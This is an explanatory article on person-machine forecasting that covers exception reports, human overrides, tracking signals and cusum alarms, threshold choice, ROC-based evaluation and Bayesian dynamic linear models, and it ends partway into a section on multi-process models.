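# Person-machine forecasting: how people's role changes as models need fewer corrections

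## What people and models each do in a forecasting system

In person-machine forecasting, computer models and people make forecasts together. Typically the models calculate the numbers, while people decide what to forecast, add what they know, change some of the results and take responsibility for the final forecast. Companies forecast sales and stock this way, and weather services use similar methods for temperature and rain.

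People and models usually divide the work because there are too many forecasts for people to review one by one. In the 1980s a distributor of car parts in Victoria, Australia, stocked about 60,000 parts and ordered more once a month from its parent company, a Japanese car manufacturer. Orders took about two months to arrive, so the distributor needed a new sales forecast for every part each month. Snyder (1989), in *A Computerized System for Forecasting Spare Parts Sales*, describes the forecasting system he designed for the distributor. He concluded that managers could not be extensively involved at this scale, however useful their knowledge of the market might be. At one minute per part, checking every forecast would take 1,000 hours a month, the full working time of about six people. Fildes, Goodwin and Lawrence (2003), in *The Design Features of Forecasting Support Systems and their Effectiveness*,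 say that forecasts for more than 10,000 products are common, often with a new set due each week.

Snyder let the computer forecast everything and showed an executive only the parts with unduly large errors. In ordinary months these filled a few hundred lines of printout and made up less than 1 per cent of the range.

### One product through one month

Suppose that one of the parts is a set of brake pads, and that the model forecasts sales of 100 sets for March. That number is the *baseline forecast*, the forecast a model produces before any person changes it. The distributor then sells 160 sets. The *forecast error*, in Snyder's convention, is sales minus forecast, here +60. He used a refinement of exponential smoothing, a method in which each new forecast is the old one plus a fraction of the latest error:

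next forecast = old forecast + α × (sales − old forecast)

With α, the smoothing parameter, at 0.2, the baseline forecast for April is 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 112.

An *exception report* lists the forecasts or forecast errors that have crossed a set limit, called the *threshold*, and therefore go to a person. As Forecast Pro, a vendor of forecasting software, describes it, the program compares two values for every item and lists the item if they differ by too much. The two values may be sales and forecast, as they are here. If the threshold for brake pads is 50 sets in either direction, an error of +60 puts them on the list. The program may also compare the new forecast with last year's sales, which reveals an odd forecast before anyone uses it to order stock. Snyder's program ranked the list by the size of each error relative to the error expected for that part, so that the executive could start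 with the worst.

The executive now has to find out what happened. Perhaps a clerk typed 70 for an order of 7. In that case, true sales were 97, the true error was −3, and the April baseline should have been 99.4. The executive corrects the record and has the model recalculate.

A rival shop may instead have closed for good, in which case its customers will keep coming. The model corrects only a fifth of the gap each month, so after five updates its forecast would still be about 20 sets too low. The executive can replace the model's forecast of 112 with 160. This is an *override*, which means that a person replaces or adjusts a number the model has produced. *Intervention* is the broader term for any human action on a forecasting system, including correcting the record as well as overriding a forecast.

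Another possibility is that several garages happened to restock in the same week. In that case nothing needs correcting, and an executive who raises the forecast to 160 makes it worse. A *fault* is a forecast that is materially wrong for a reason a person could find and correct. The typing mistake and the closed rival both produce faults, but the chance restocking does not, even though its error is as large.

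### Three jobs for people

West and Harrison (1989), in *Subjective intervention in formal models*, treat the model as one component of a forecasting system and the people who use it as another. Those people do at least three jobs, and one person often does more than one of them.

People supply ideas before the system produces any numbers. They decide what to forecast, which causes matter and what news the data lack. When Snyder chose the distributor's model, he left out seasons because most parts showed no important seasonal effect. He also decided against predicting a part's sales from those of a similar part for an older car, because design changes made the comparison unreliable. *Forecasting at Scale* (Taylor and Letham, 2017) describes a model built at Facebook for analysts who know their business well but know very little about time series methods. These analysts can enter the size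 of a market, which caps growth, or the date of a product launch, when the growth rate may change. *Human judgment*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, describes a narrower variant from retailing called "human-guided learning". The forecaster only marks which periods contain a promotion or other special event, and an algorithm estimates how much the event will change sales.

The brake pads example illustrates the job of correcting particular forecasts. This is the most visible of the three jobs because every override leaves an original and a corrected forecast that someone can later compare. All three of the British food and drink manufacturers that Fildes and colleagues studied overrode their systems' forecasts, though not equally often. In one firm the account managers, who dealt with the supermarkets, were responsible for the final forecast, and in another the forecasting manager was.

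Supervising means looking after the whole system by setting the thresholds, watching whether errors are growing across the range, and judging when the model no longer fits. It also means looking for patterns across the exception report. One part on the report probably reflects something specific to that part, but five hundred new entries in one month point to a common cause, such as a broken data feed. This job is easy to neglect. Once the Victorian system was running, the distributor's budget allowed no formal evaluation of it, only some aggregate figures on stock levels and stockouts. Fildes and colleagues likewise saw little effort in their three firms to find out how the overrides affected accuracy.

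### Calculation and outside knowledge

Fildes and colleagues divide a typical sales history into regular patterns (trend, season, a stable response to advertising), irregular movements caused by foreseeable events such as promotions, and noise, which nobody can forecast. Given enough data, the model should forecast the regular patterns and people should forecast the effects of the events.

The main reason to leave regular patterns to the model is that people misread noise. A model applies the same rule to every part in every month. People give the latest figures too much weight, according to *Human judgment*, and they see trends in random series. They also expect a forecast to look like the history before it. If monthly brake pad sales vary randomly around a steady 100, the best forecast for each of the next six months is 100, but people tend to add ups and downs because a flat line looks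 strange to them.

Fildes and colleagues infer that each task has an "effort budget", drawing on psychological research in which people weigh the effort of a judgement against the accuracy it seems likely to bring. A planner who uses that effort to redo the trend has less left for the promotion. The planner may also count the same cause twice, once in the baseline and again in the adjustment.

People's advantage is that they know things the data leave out. A salesperson may sense from a conversation that a customer is about to cut back, an impression that no database holds. People can also help identify which causes act together. Ten variables have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples, as *Human judgment* points out, and a regression with many such terms is hard to estimate or interpret. Someone who knows the trade may be able to name the few combinations worth including.

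*Database Models and Managerial Intuition* found that, in five business forecasting situations, combining a simple database model with a manager's judgement outperformed either one alone. On average, the combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, by 0.09, or 16 per cent, over the better of the two. The managers evidently had information that these simple models lacked, though richer models might have left the managers less to add.

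The boundary between the two kinds of work can move. Good statistical models now use company records of a promotion's discount, length and advertising. Promotions were long the standard example of something only people could take into account, but *Human judgment* treats that argument as increasingly outdated. Work can also shift from models to people. In one year, the Victorian distributor expected about 20,000 new parts with no sales history. Where data are that scarce, Fildes and colleagues would have the person estimate part of the regular pattern too.

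### Four arrangements

**People review every forecast.** This suits a small number of high-stakes forecasts. Olavson, who led a team at Google that planned infrastructure capacity, gives the example of data centres in *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (2019). Google has to plan them years ahead from one global series with a limited history, and a shortage of space costs far more than empty space. Analysts might prepare three forecasts based on different theories of growth: one from expected revenue, one from past use of computing and storage, and one from past power consumption. For such high-stakes plans, internal customers, finance staff and operations staff agree on a single forecast. If the customers' figure differs greatly from the statistical one, they must all understand why before they approve a forecast.

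**People review the flagged forecasts.** People at the Victorian distributor read only the forecasts with large measured errors, and the system that Taylor and Letham describe works the same way. Their software simulates forecasts at past dates, compares the results with those of simpler methods, and passes the problem cases to an analyst in order of priority. The analyst can then adjust the model itself, whereas the brake pad override changed only one number.

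**People audit samples and maintain the model.** In a *random audit*, staff review forecasts drawn by chance, whether or not the exception report flagged them. If 2 per cent of 60,000 forecasts had faults, a random sample of 200 would contain about four of them on average, enough to reveal a problem. Repairing all 1,200 would require changes to the data or the model. For large sets of short-range forecasts, Olavson's main concern is already the time data scientists spend cleaning data, choosing inputs and developing models, most of it before routine forecasting begins.

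**People decide only what to forecast and how to use the forecasts.** Olavson sees no time for human review when forecasts change at least daily. But if running out of brake pads costs more than holding too many, someone still has to decide to stock for a high quantile of demand, such as the level that demand should not exceed 95 times in 100.

Not every organisation goes through these as successive stages. In Google's planning for server components, customers' forecasts originally drove the plan, with poor results. Olavson's team then spent several quarters working on statistical forecasts that were meant to remove people from the process entirely. Google never used them because their ranges were so wide that the company would have had to triple its safety stock to meet its delivery targets. Olavson came to favour a process in which statistical benchmarks and customers' forecasts are checked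 against each other.

A company may not get better at using its forecasting system over time. In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin (2021) followed demand forecasting at a pharmaceutical company for fifteen years and found that it continued to use its system poorly. A single organisation can also use several arrangements at once, with close review for a few costly items and none for thousands of cheap ones. Olavson's test for choosing among them is the return on human time, which compares the cost a better forecast saves in one planning cycle with the hours it takes to produce.

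### Management by exception

The practice of reviewing only the exceptions is older than the computer. In *Shop Management*, first presented in 1903, Frederick Taylor (1911) described the manager of a large business "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, each of which he believes he must initial. Under Taylor's "exception principle", the manager instead receives short comparative summaries on which an assistant has marked the especially good and especially bad departures from past averages or standards. The manager can take in the state of the business in a few minutes, and then has time to consider broad policy and the character of the important men under him.

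A forecasting exception report still compares results with a standard, and it usually still flags deviations in both directions, since selling far more than forecast is as much an error as selling far less. But a program replaces the assistant who read everything. It applies only the tests that someone has written into it, so the report omits any fault those tests don't cover.

Older texts call such systems "man-machine" or "man-computer". Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, expected men to set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results while computers did the routine work. *Experience with a Successful System for Forecasting and Inventory Control*, from the 1970s, describes a "man-computer partnership" that managed stock in several branch warehouses, with manual overrides and exception reporting. Recent authors tend to call much the same thing "human in the loop".

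### What the evidence has to settle

Only comparing both the model's forecasts and the changed forecasts with actual sales, across many cases, can show whether people's changes help. An executive who replaces the model's forecast of 112 with 160 may be right about the brake pads but still, over a few hundred such changes, make the forecasts less accurate.

An exception report can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a flagged forecast that has no fault, such as the one for brake pads after the chance restocking. A *missed fault* is a faulty forecast that the report does not flag. If the rival's closure had raised sales to only 140, the error of 40 would have been under the threshold of 50, and the executive would not have heard about it.

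Supervisors may not be able to act when they are needed. Someone who rarely sees a faulty forecast may lack the practice to recognise one, or the time to deal with many at once. After a takeover, the executive at the Victorian distributor was faced with a report several centimetres thick and put it on a shelf without telling anyone.

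## Automatic alarms and the choice of threshold, from 1959

With a threshold of 50 sets, a brake pad forecast that is 40 sets too low every month never appears in the exception report, even though the distributor keeps running out. Because of how their forecasting method worked, designers of inventory systems in the early 1960s needed an alarm for errors that were each too small to notice but all in the same direction.

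### Exponential smoothing and its lag

Robert Brown developed exponential smoothing while working as an analyst for the US Navy. According to *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2006), he first used it in 1944 to track submarines, in a mechanical device that helped destroyers aim depth charges. In the early 1950s he adapted it to figures that arrive at intervals, such as monthly demand, and applied it to the Navy's spare parts. His first book on the subject, *Statistical Forecasting for Inventory Control*, came out in 1959.

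In the simple version of the method, which produced the brake pad forecast, each new forecast is the old one plus a fraction α of the latest error. The old forecast came from the same formula a month earlier, so it already reflects demand in all earlier months. With α at 0.1, the latest month's demand has a weight of 10 per cent in the new forecast, the month before it 9 per cent and the month before that 8.1 per cent. The method is called exponential smoothing because these weights shrink exponentially. For each item, the computer stores a single number instead of the several months of history that a moving average needs. That saving led the Navy to adopt the method throughout its inventory systems.

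A low α keeps random ups and downs from moving the forecast much. IBM's *IMPACT* (1962), a manual for distributors who were putting their inventories on a computer, recommended 0.1 based on experience with a number of firms. But a low α also makes the forecast slow to follow a real change, as in the case of the closed rival. At 0.1, a lasting rise of 60 units still leaves a gap of 60 × 0.9⁶, or about 32 units, after six months. Under a steady trend, the forecast never catches up. Its error settles at the monthly growth divided by α, so if demand for an item grows by 2 units a month, the forecast ends up 20 units too low.

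Raising α to 0.5 would close nearly all of the 60-unit gap in six months, but the forecast would then react to random variation in every month when nothing had changed. IBM kept the low α and added an alarm. The "self-monitoring" system was meant to handle the routine decisions and notify someone when a forecast needed outside intervention.

### The tracking signal

If a forecast is sound, its errors are positive about as often as negative, and their running total stays near zero. A *tracking signal* is a running statistic that shows whether a model's errors have become biased in one direction. The version in IBM's manual is

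tracking signal = sum of errors ÷ mean absolute deviation

The mean absolute deviation, or MAD, is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. Dividing by it lets the same limit work for an item that sells ten a month and one that sells ten thousand. The table shows one item over eight months.

| Month | Error | Running total | MAD | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
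| 2 | −4 | −1 | 3.5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 13 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 5 | 18 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 26 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

A limit of 4 raises the alarm in month 7, although that month's error is smaller than those of the two months before it. (The MAD here is a plain average. IBM updated it by exponential smoothing, which again saves storage.)

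In IBM's example, the limits were +4 and −4, and random variation alone would cross them 5 per cent of the time. For the Victorian distributor's 60,000 parts, that would mean 3,000 chance alarms a month. Unless the cause was plain, IBM advised users to note the first alarm and wait, because a chance crossing should be back within the limits at the next forecast. If the alarm came again, the user reset the running total to zero, so that old errors would not keep triggering it, and looked for a cause. If demand had moved to a new level, the user could set the forecast to the latest demand, or part of the way there if unsure. If demand had begun to trend, the item needed a different model.

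This advice is too optimistic about freak orders. After such an order, the running total of errors shrinks only as fast as the forecast recovers, so with α at 0.1 about nine-tenths of the freak error is still in the total a month later. The 5 per cent figure is also doubtful. *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) concluded that the control limits then available could give false-alarm rates substantially different from the stated ones.

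D. W. Trigg proposed another signal in 1964. He replaced the running total with a smoothed error, which gives recent errors more weight:

smoothed error = β × latest error + (1 − β) × previous smoothed error

Dividing this by a MAD smoothed with the same β gives a signal between −1 and +1. The signal is near zero when the errors cancel out and near −1 or +1 when they nearly all have the same sign. Suppose β is 0.2 and the item in the table enters month 5 with a smoothed error of 0 and a MAD of 2.5. Trigg's signal is then 0.38, 0.60, 0.69 and 0.79 over the last four months. Baylor University's *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts* gives 0.74 as the limit for this β, so the alarm comes in month 8. The one-month difference from the first signal proves little, because the two limits may produce false alarms at different rates.

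### Cumulative-sum charts, and which alarm is faster

Manufacturers already used running totals to control production processes. Harrison and Davies (1964), in *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques*, brought the method to sales forecasting at Imperial Chemical Industries, the British chemicals company. The user of a cusum chart plots the running total of errors each month and looks at its slope. For the item in the table, the line stays close to zero for four months and then climbs by an average of 6.5 a month, which dates the change to month 5. The slope is informative whatever the level of the total. If earlier errors had left the total at −20, the simple tracking signal would have to rise past zero before it could raise an alarm on the positive side. A cusum test avoids that delay by comparing the latest total with earlier totals.

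Harrison and Davies intended cusums to detect changes in the pattern of fairly steady demand and, where demand changes often, to detect when the forecasting system itself is no longer adequate. They also studied how to tell a new level of demand from a new trend, because the two need different repairs. If the forecast is held fixed, a new level gives the cusum a straight slope, while a new trend gives it a curve that keeps getting steeper. Later statisticians related cusums to Bayesian monitoring, which compares the working model with an alternative as each figure arrives.

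In *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, Gardner (1985) compared the running total divided by MAD, which he called the CUSUM, with Trigg's smoothed error. He simulated 1,000 series with a constant level and then added a lasting jump to each. To make the comparison fair, he set the limits so that each signal gave a false alarm about once in 100 periods. The table gives the average number of periods each signal took to detect the jump, with β at 0.1 throughout.

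| Size of jump, in standard deviations | CUSUM, α = 0.1 | Smoothed error, α = 0.1 | CUSUM, α = 0.3 | Smoothed error, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.1 | 56.9 | 23.7 | 78.8 |
| 1.0 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The smoothed error detects large jumps slightly faster than the sum of errors does, but it detects small ones very slowly. While the forecast catches up, a jump of 60 units adds 60/α to the sum of errors, or 600 units when α is 0.1, and that amount stays in the sum. The smoothed error rises and then falls as the errors shrink, often before it has crossed its limit.

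Gardner recommended the CUSUM for expensive or fast-moving items, where even a small change in demand requires someone to expedite or cancel orders. For cheap, slow-moving items he preferred the smoothed error because it does not signal small changes, which may not be worth people's time to review. *Dominant tracking signals*, however, compared the two using new performance measures and found the smoothed error substantially better.

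In 2006 Gardner wrote that tracking signals had disappeared from the research literature, but they remained in software. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model*, a documentation page for its business software, describes a program that divides the error total by the mean absolute deviation (MAD) and compares the result with a limit stored for each article.

Statisticians have since developed better-founded limits. Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov (2025), in *Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors*, record a model's errors over a training period and then test whether later errors behave the same way. They set the limit so that only about 5 per cent of series without a change should ever raise an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts, whereas IBM's 5 per cent applied afresh to every forecast. The method needs only the errors, and Britain's Royal Mail supplied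 those from its daily parcel forecasts for one delivery office, without the parcel counts or the forecasts. After training on July to October 2020, the test raised an alarm on 2 December, when the Christmas peak began. In monthly data on emergency hospital admissions for gallstones, it detected a change of trend within two to four months. Fitting a new seasonal model would have required at least 24 months of data after the change.

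This method also works less well with exponential smoothing. The model adapts to a new level of demand, so the errors drift back towards zero and there is little for the test to detect unless α is small. The test can still detect that demand has become more variable, because greater variability increases the squared errors.

### Letting the model correct itself

Trigg and Leach (1967), in *Exponential Smoothing with an Adaptive Response Rate*, proposed that when a tracking signal detects a lagging forecast, the program should speed up the forecast without waiting for a person. In their simplest system, α is set each month to the size of Trigg's signal. It stays low while errors cancel out, keeping the forecast steady, and rises when errors pile up on one side. For the item in the first table, α would reach 0.79 by month 8, and the next forecast would change by 79 per cent of the latest error.

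However, a single unusual order also raises the signal. Suppose the item's error in month 5 is 20 units because of one such order. Trigg's signal jumps to 0.67, so the forecast rises by 13 units. In month 6 demand returns to its old level and the error is −13. The positive and negative errors nearly cancel in the smoothed error, so α falls to 0.07 and the forecast comes down by less than one unit. The forecast has moved too far in response to noise and then barely been corrected. With α fixed at 0.2, it would have risen by only 4 units in month 5.

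Early trials of adaptive methods looked much better than this example suggests. In 1965 W. M. Chow reported that a different adaptive scheme, which tries a slightly higher and a slightly lower α each month, had beaten a fixed α on 68 of 69 series. Gardner (1983), in *Evolutionary Operation of the Exponential Smoothing Parameter*, found that Chow had left a term out of the trend forecast. Both models therefore lagged behind any trend, and the adaptive one could partly compensate by raising its α. Gardner reran the comparison with the correct formula on the four series that still existed. On pure noise around a constant mean, the adaptive model's mean squared error was 692, against 587 for a fixed α of 0.1. The adaptive model clearly beat both of the fixed values he tried on only one of the four series.

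Four series are too few to settle much, but Gardner could also cite three large studies that had found little difference between adaptive and fixed smoothing. He acknowledged that adaptive models might still be useful if they reduced the need for manual intervention. In his 2006 review he found one adaptive method, published in 2004, that had significantly improved accuracy in a test on 25,704 one-month-ahead forecasts. Someone must first use past data to fit the method's rule for changing α.

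### Few faults, many false alarms

Whatever statistic the alarm uses, someone has to choose the limit. Take 60,000 forecasts, of which 1 per cent, or 600, are faulty. Suppose that the alarm flags 80 per cent of the faulty forecasts and 2 per cent of the sound ones:

- 600 × 0.80 = 480 real faults flagged
- 59,400 × 0.02 = 1,188 false alarms

The exception report has 1,668 lines, of which 480, or 29 per cent, flag forecasts that are actually faulty. Most flags are false even when the alarm seems accurate, because only one forecast in 100 is faulty.

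A better model now cuts the faults to 0.2 per cent, or 120, while the alarm stays the same. The alarm flags 96 of the faults and about 1,198 sound forecasts, a total of about 1,294. The improvement has removed four-fifths of the faults but less than a quarter of the reviewer's work. Only 7 per cent of the flagged forecasts are faulty, or one in thirteen or fourteen, compared with one in every three or four before.

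### When a flag is worth reviewing

A review costs time whether or not the forecast is faulty. If the flag is real, the organisation gains from the correction. If it is false, the reviewer may still "correct" a sound forecast and make it worse. Let p be the chance that a flag is real, g the gain from correcting a fault, c the cost of a review and h the expected harm from altering a sound forecast. A review gains g with probability p, loses h with probability 1 − p and costs c every time. It is therefore worth doing when

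p × g > c + (1 − p) × h

Take g = 100, c = 10 and h = 20. At 29 per cent, the expected gain is 29 and the expected cost is 10 + 0.71 × 20 = 24, so the review pays. At 7 per cent, the gain is 7 and the cost is almost 29. Solving the rule for p gives the break-even point:

p > (c + h) ÷ (g + h) = 30 ÷ 120 = 25 per cent

The break-even point depends heavily on the harm term, h. If a reviewer never altered a sound forecast, h would be 0 and the break-even point would be 10 per cent. It also depends on the gain, g, which must allow for faults that the reviewer looks at but fails to correct. If the reviewer corrects only seven in ten, g falls to 70 and the break-even point rises to 33 per cent, so even the original report is no longer worthwhile. An organisation that has never measured its reviewers' changes knows neither g nor h, so it cannot tell whether its exception report is worthwhile.

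### What a higher threshold costs

The obvious response to a report that is 93 per cent false alarms is to raise the threshold. The cost is more missed faults, and a simple model shows how many. Suppose that the errors of sound forecasts follow a normal distribution around zero, that a fault pushes the error up by 2.9 standard deviations, and that the report flags errors above the threshold. A threshold of 2.05 standard deviations then gives the 80 per cent detection and 2 per cent false alarms used so far. For the better model, with its 120 faults, the choice looks like this:

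| Threshold, in standard deviations | Flags | Real faults found | Faults missed | Share of flags that are real | Net value of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 1,294 | 96 | 24 | 7% | −27,300 |
| 2.9 | 172 | 60 | 60 | 35% | 2,000 |
| 3.2 | 87 | 46 | 74 | 53% | 2,900 |
| 3.8 | 26 | 22 | 98 | 84% | 1,900 |

Reviewing becomes worthwhile again, but even the best of these thresholds leaves 74 of the company's 120 faults in place, compared with 24 before. The 3.8 threshold gives the fewest false alarms but is worth less than the 3.2 threshold, because it misses too many real faults to avoid a few false alarms. Since raising the threshold reduces the number of exceptions without changing the forecasts, a fall in exceptions is not in itself evidence of better forecasts.

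The average share of real flags can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding flags that are not worth reviewing. In the original system, with 600 faults, 29 per cent of flags were real and reviewing all of them was worthwhile overall. Yet a forecast that only just crossed the 2.05 threshold had about a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, far below the break-even point. The gains from reviewing the large errors at the top of the list offset the losses from reviewing the small ones. Raising the threshold to 2.65 would increase the net value of reviewing from about 7,600 to about 25,200, even though missed faults would double from 120 to about 240. The review rule therefore has to hold for the last flag on the list as well as for the average one. Snyder's printout ranked parts by relative error, so the executive could work down the list and stop when the cases were no longer worth the time.

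These figures depend on knowing how large a typical fault is and on all faults costing the same. An expensive part may justify a lower threshold than a cheap one, which is why Gardner advised monitoring the two differently.

### Judging forecasts by the exceptional cases

All of these alarms go off after a forecast has failed. Managers would often rather know about an exceptional month before it happens, which means the forecast has to trigger the alarm. Gorr (2009), in *Forecast accuracy measures for exception reporting using receiver operating characteristic curves*, argued that the usual accuracy measures are the wrong test for such forecasts. They describe the typical error, and most months are ordinary, so a method that always forecasts something close to the average can score well without ever predicting a surge.

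Gorr borrowed the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which researchers in many fields use to assess how well a method identifies exceptional behaviour. The US government's Space Weather Prediction Center, in *ROC (Receiver Operating Characteristic) curves*, defines the hit rate as the share of actual events that a forecast flagged, and the false-alarm rate as the share of non-events that it flagged. Plotting the two rates against each other for every threshold traces the curve. The thresholds of 2.05, 2.9 and 3.2 in the last table give three points on such a curve, with hit rates of 80, 50 and 38 per cent and false-alarm rates of 2, 0.19 and 0.07 per cent respectively. A method without skill lies on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

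Gorr's case study was serious violent crime in Pittsburgh. The linked research data, *Crime Hot Spot Forecasting*, come from the city police's offence reports and emergency calls between 1990 and 1998. Gorr compared univariate methods, which forecast crime from its own past, with multivariate models, which add leading indicators. He found that the simplest univariate method apart from the naïve benchmark was best for ordinary conditions by conventional measures, while the most complex multivariate model was best for exceptional conditions by ROC measures. A police department that chose its model by average accuracy would therefore have received poor warnings of exceptional conditions.

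The result does not hold for all data. Gorr and Schneider (2013), in *Large-change forecast accuracy*, applied the same approach to monthly business series from the M3-Competition, a public contest between forecasting methods. They tested how well each method predicted exceptionally large declines in demand, using only part of the area under the ROC curve as the score. Complex univariate methods did well, and the best methods for large declines were also the best by conventional accuracy. This may be because none of the methods used leading indicators like those in the Pittsburgh model.

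An ROC curve can show which method identifies exceptions best, but choosing the threshold also requires knowing how common faults are and the costs in the review rule. In the 60,000-forecast example, the model improves and faults become rarer. The alarm's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, so its point on the curve does not move, but the share of flags that mark real faults drops from 29 to 7 per cent.

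Gorr (2011) proposed in *Forecasting Exceptional Demand* that organisations use models for exceptional demand alongside the models that forecast ordinary demand, so that they need not choose one model for both. Police analysts can divide the work in a similar way. A forecasting module published by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, leaves the prediction of large changes in crime to more advanced models and uses Trigg's signal of 1964 to detect changes that have already begun.

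## Putting the forecaster's knowledge into the model, 1971 to 1989

A tracking signal detects a change only after the forecasts have gone wrong, even if someone in the company knew about the change weeks earlier. In the 1970s Jeff Harrison and C. F. Stevens developed a method that let forecasters put such knowledge into the model. Harrison had already helped bring cusum charts to sales forecasting at ICI. He became the first chair of statistics at the University of Warwick, where he kept promoting close contacts between statisticians and industry, according to his former student Jim Smith in *In Memoriam*.

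In *A Bayesian Approach to Short-Term Forecasting*, Harrison and Stevens (1971) started from the events that upset conventional systems, namely changes of trend or slope and passing disturbances. They described these events explicitly in the model and used each new figure to recalculate the probability that one had happened. In *Bayesian Forecasting*, Harrison and Stevens (1976) also emphasised the formal inclusion of "the forecaster" in the system.

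In Bayesian statistics, a probability can express how strongly someone believes something, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising that belief when data arrive. The belief before the data is the *prior*, and the revised belief is the *posterior*. A prior may come from past sales, a salesperson's phone call or both, so a forecaster can change a forecast by changing the prior.

### A level that drifts

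Harrison and Stevens based their method on the *dynamic linear model*. In its simplest form, sales vary around an underlying level, which itself drifts a little from month to month:

sales this month = level this month + noise

level this month = level last month + drift

Nobody can observe the level directly. The program stores an estimate of it, m, and a variance, C, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If W is the variance of the drift and V is the variance of the noise, the program updates the estimate each month in three steps:

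1. Before the sales figure arrives, the estimate stays at m, but the possible drift makes it less certain. Its variance rises to R = C + W.
2. The program calculates the weight for the new figure, A = R ÷ (R + V).
3. The new estimate is m + A × (sales − m), and its variance is A × V.

Step 3 is exponential smoothing with A in place of α, but A varies. It is high when the level is poorly known compared with the noise in sales, and low when the level is well known. If W and V stay the same and nobody intervenes, A settles at a constant value and the method becomes ordinary exponential smoothing.

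Larger models add a growth rate, a seasonal pattern or the effect of an outside variable such as price. Each component has its own estimate and variance, and the program follows the same steps with matrices instead of single numbers. Engineers know this procedure as the Kalman filter.

### Acting before a known event

Oakley's thesis, *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models* (2019), applies these methods to patients' kidney function after heart surgery. It follows West and Harrison in dividing interventions into two kinds. In a *feed-forward* intervention, the forecaster knows something is about to happen and changes the model beforehand. In a *feedback* intervention, the forecaster changes the model after the forecasts have gone wrong, usually in response to an alarm.

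Suppose the level estimate for a product after step 1 is 100 with a variance of 4, and the noise has a variance of 25. The forecaster learns that a customer is leaving and expects the level to fall by 30, with a standard deviation of 10. This adds 100 (10 squared) to the variance of the level, so the prior becomes 70 with a variance of 104.

Sales that month turn out to be 80. The weight on this figure is 104 ÷ 129, or 0.81, and the new estimate is

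70 + 0.81 × (80 − 70) = 78

Without the intervention, the weight would have been 4 ÷ 29, or 0.14, and the estimate would have been

100 + 0.14 × (80 − 100) = 97

The forecaster overestimated the fall by about 10 units. Because the forecaster had entered a large standard deviation along with the guess, the first month's sales corrected most of the error.

West and Harrison showed in 1989 how to build almost any form of subjective information into a Bayesian model. The forecaster can discard an observation, increase the uncertainty of a component or shift its expected value. The table shows what each choice would do in this example, given the same sales of 80.

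| Intervention | Prior estimate | Prior variance | Weight on sales | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4 | 0.14 | 97 |
| Discard this month's sales | 100 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| Widen the uncertainty | 100 | 104 | 0.81 | 84 |
| Shift the level and widen the uncertainty | 70 | 104 | 0.81 | 78 |

Discarding a figure is appropriate when it has no bearing on the future. Oakley's example is a blocked catheter that causes a spike in a patient's measured urine output. The forecaster discards that reading by setting its noise variance to infinity, which makes its weight zero.

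Forecasters widen the model's uncertainty when they know something has changed but not by how much, or even in which direction. In Oakley's data, clinicians often gave extra fluids to patients whose kidneys were deteriorating. They would normally expect this to increase urine output, but badly damaged kidneys might not respond, and the hospital's records did not give the strength of the fluids. So Oakley increased the variances and left the expected values unchanged. For one patient who received fluids at hour 70, the model's forecasts then adapted quickly, while the same model's forecasts without the increased variances never recovered. Oakley chose this case to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often widening helps.

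When a model has several components, the forecaster can widen the uncertainty about some and not others. For example, losing a customer lowers the level once, while a new competitor may slow growth for years. Oakley recommends widening the uncertainty only for components that might have changed, unless the cause is completely unknown.

West and Harrison proved that the altered model is still a dynamic linear model, because the forecaster's shift and extra variance become part of that month's drift. The usual updating steps therefore work unchanged.

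### The difference from an override

A planner who overrides the forecast of 100 with 70 gets the same forecast for the month as the forecaster who intervenes in the model. But the override leaves the model's level at 100, and sales of 80 then bring it down only to 97, so the planner has to keep overriding the forecast. If sales stay at 80, the baseline forecast will still be about 88 after six months.

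Overrides also leave the model's measure of uncertainty unchanged, whereas the intervention in the example raises the standard deviation of the sales forecast from 5.4 to 11.4. A stock planner needs that figure to decide how much safety stock to hold while the effect of losing the customer is unclear.

Even for a one-off event, the planner has to do more than override the forecast. Suppose a planner knows that a customer will place a single extra order for 60 units and raises the forecast from 100 to 160. Sales are 160, but the model compares them with its own forecast of 100. It treats the difference as an ordinary error and raises the level by about 8 units, even though the order will not recur. To prevent this, the planner would have to subtract the order from the sales record or discard that month's figure.

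### When the forecaster is wrong

Because an intervention changes the model, a mistaken one can spoil more than one forecast. If the customer stays after all and sales remain at 100, the planner's override makes the forecast wrong for only one month. The forecaster's intervention leaves the level estimate too low, at 94 after the first month and 97 after the second.

That recovery is fast because the forecaster admitted to being unsure. If the forecaster had given a standard deviation of 2 instead of 10, the estimate would be 77 after the first month and still more than 8 units too low after six months. The forecaster's stated confidence therefore matters as much as the guess, and a program cannot check it until sales arrive.

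Overstating the uncertainty is usually less harmful than understating it, and Oakley advises forecasters to err in that direction. But if the forecaster widens the variance to 104 when nothing has changed, the level moves by 81 per cent of the next random error.

A forecaster's knowledge can also be awkward to express as a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose the forecaster has only heard a rumour and puts the chance of losing the customer at 60 per cent. The expected fall is then 18 units, which puts the prior mean at 82. But the forecaster expects the level to be near 100 if the customer stays and near 70 if the customer leaves.

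### Deciding whether a change will last

Harrison and Stevens could represent such a choice between different futures with what they called *multi-process models*. The program runs several versions of the model and calculates the probability of each from the data.

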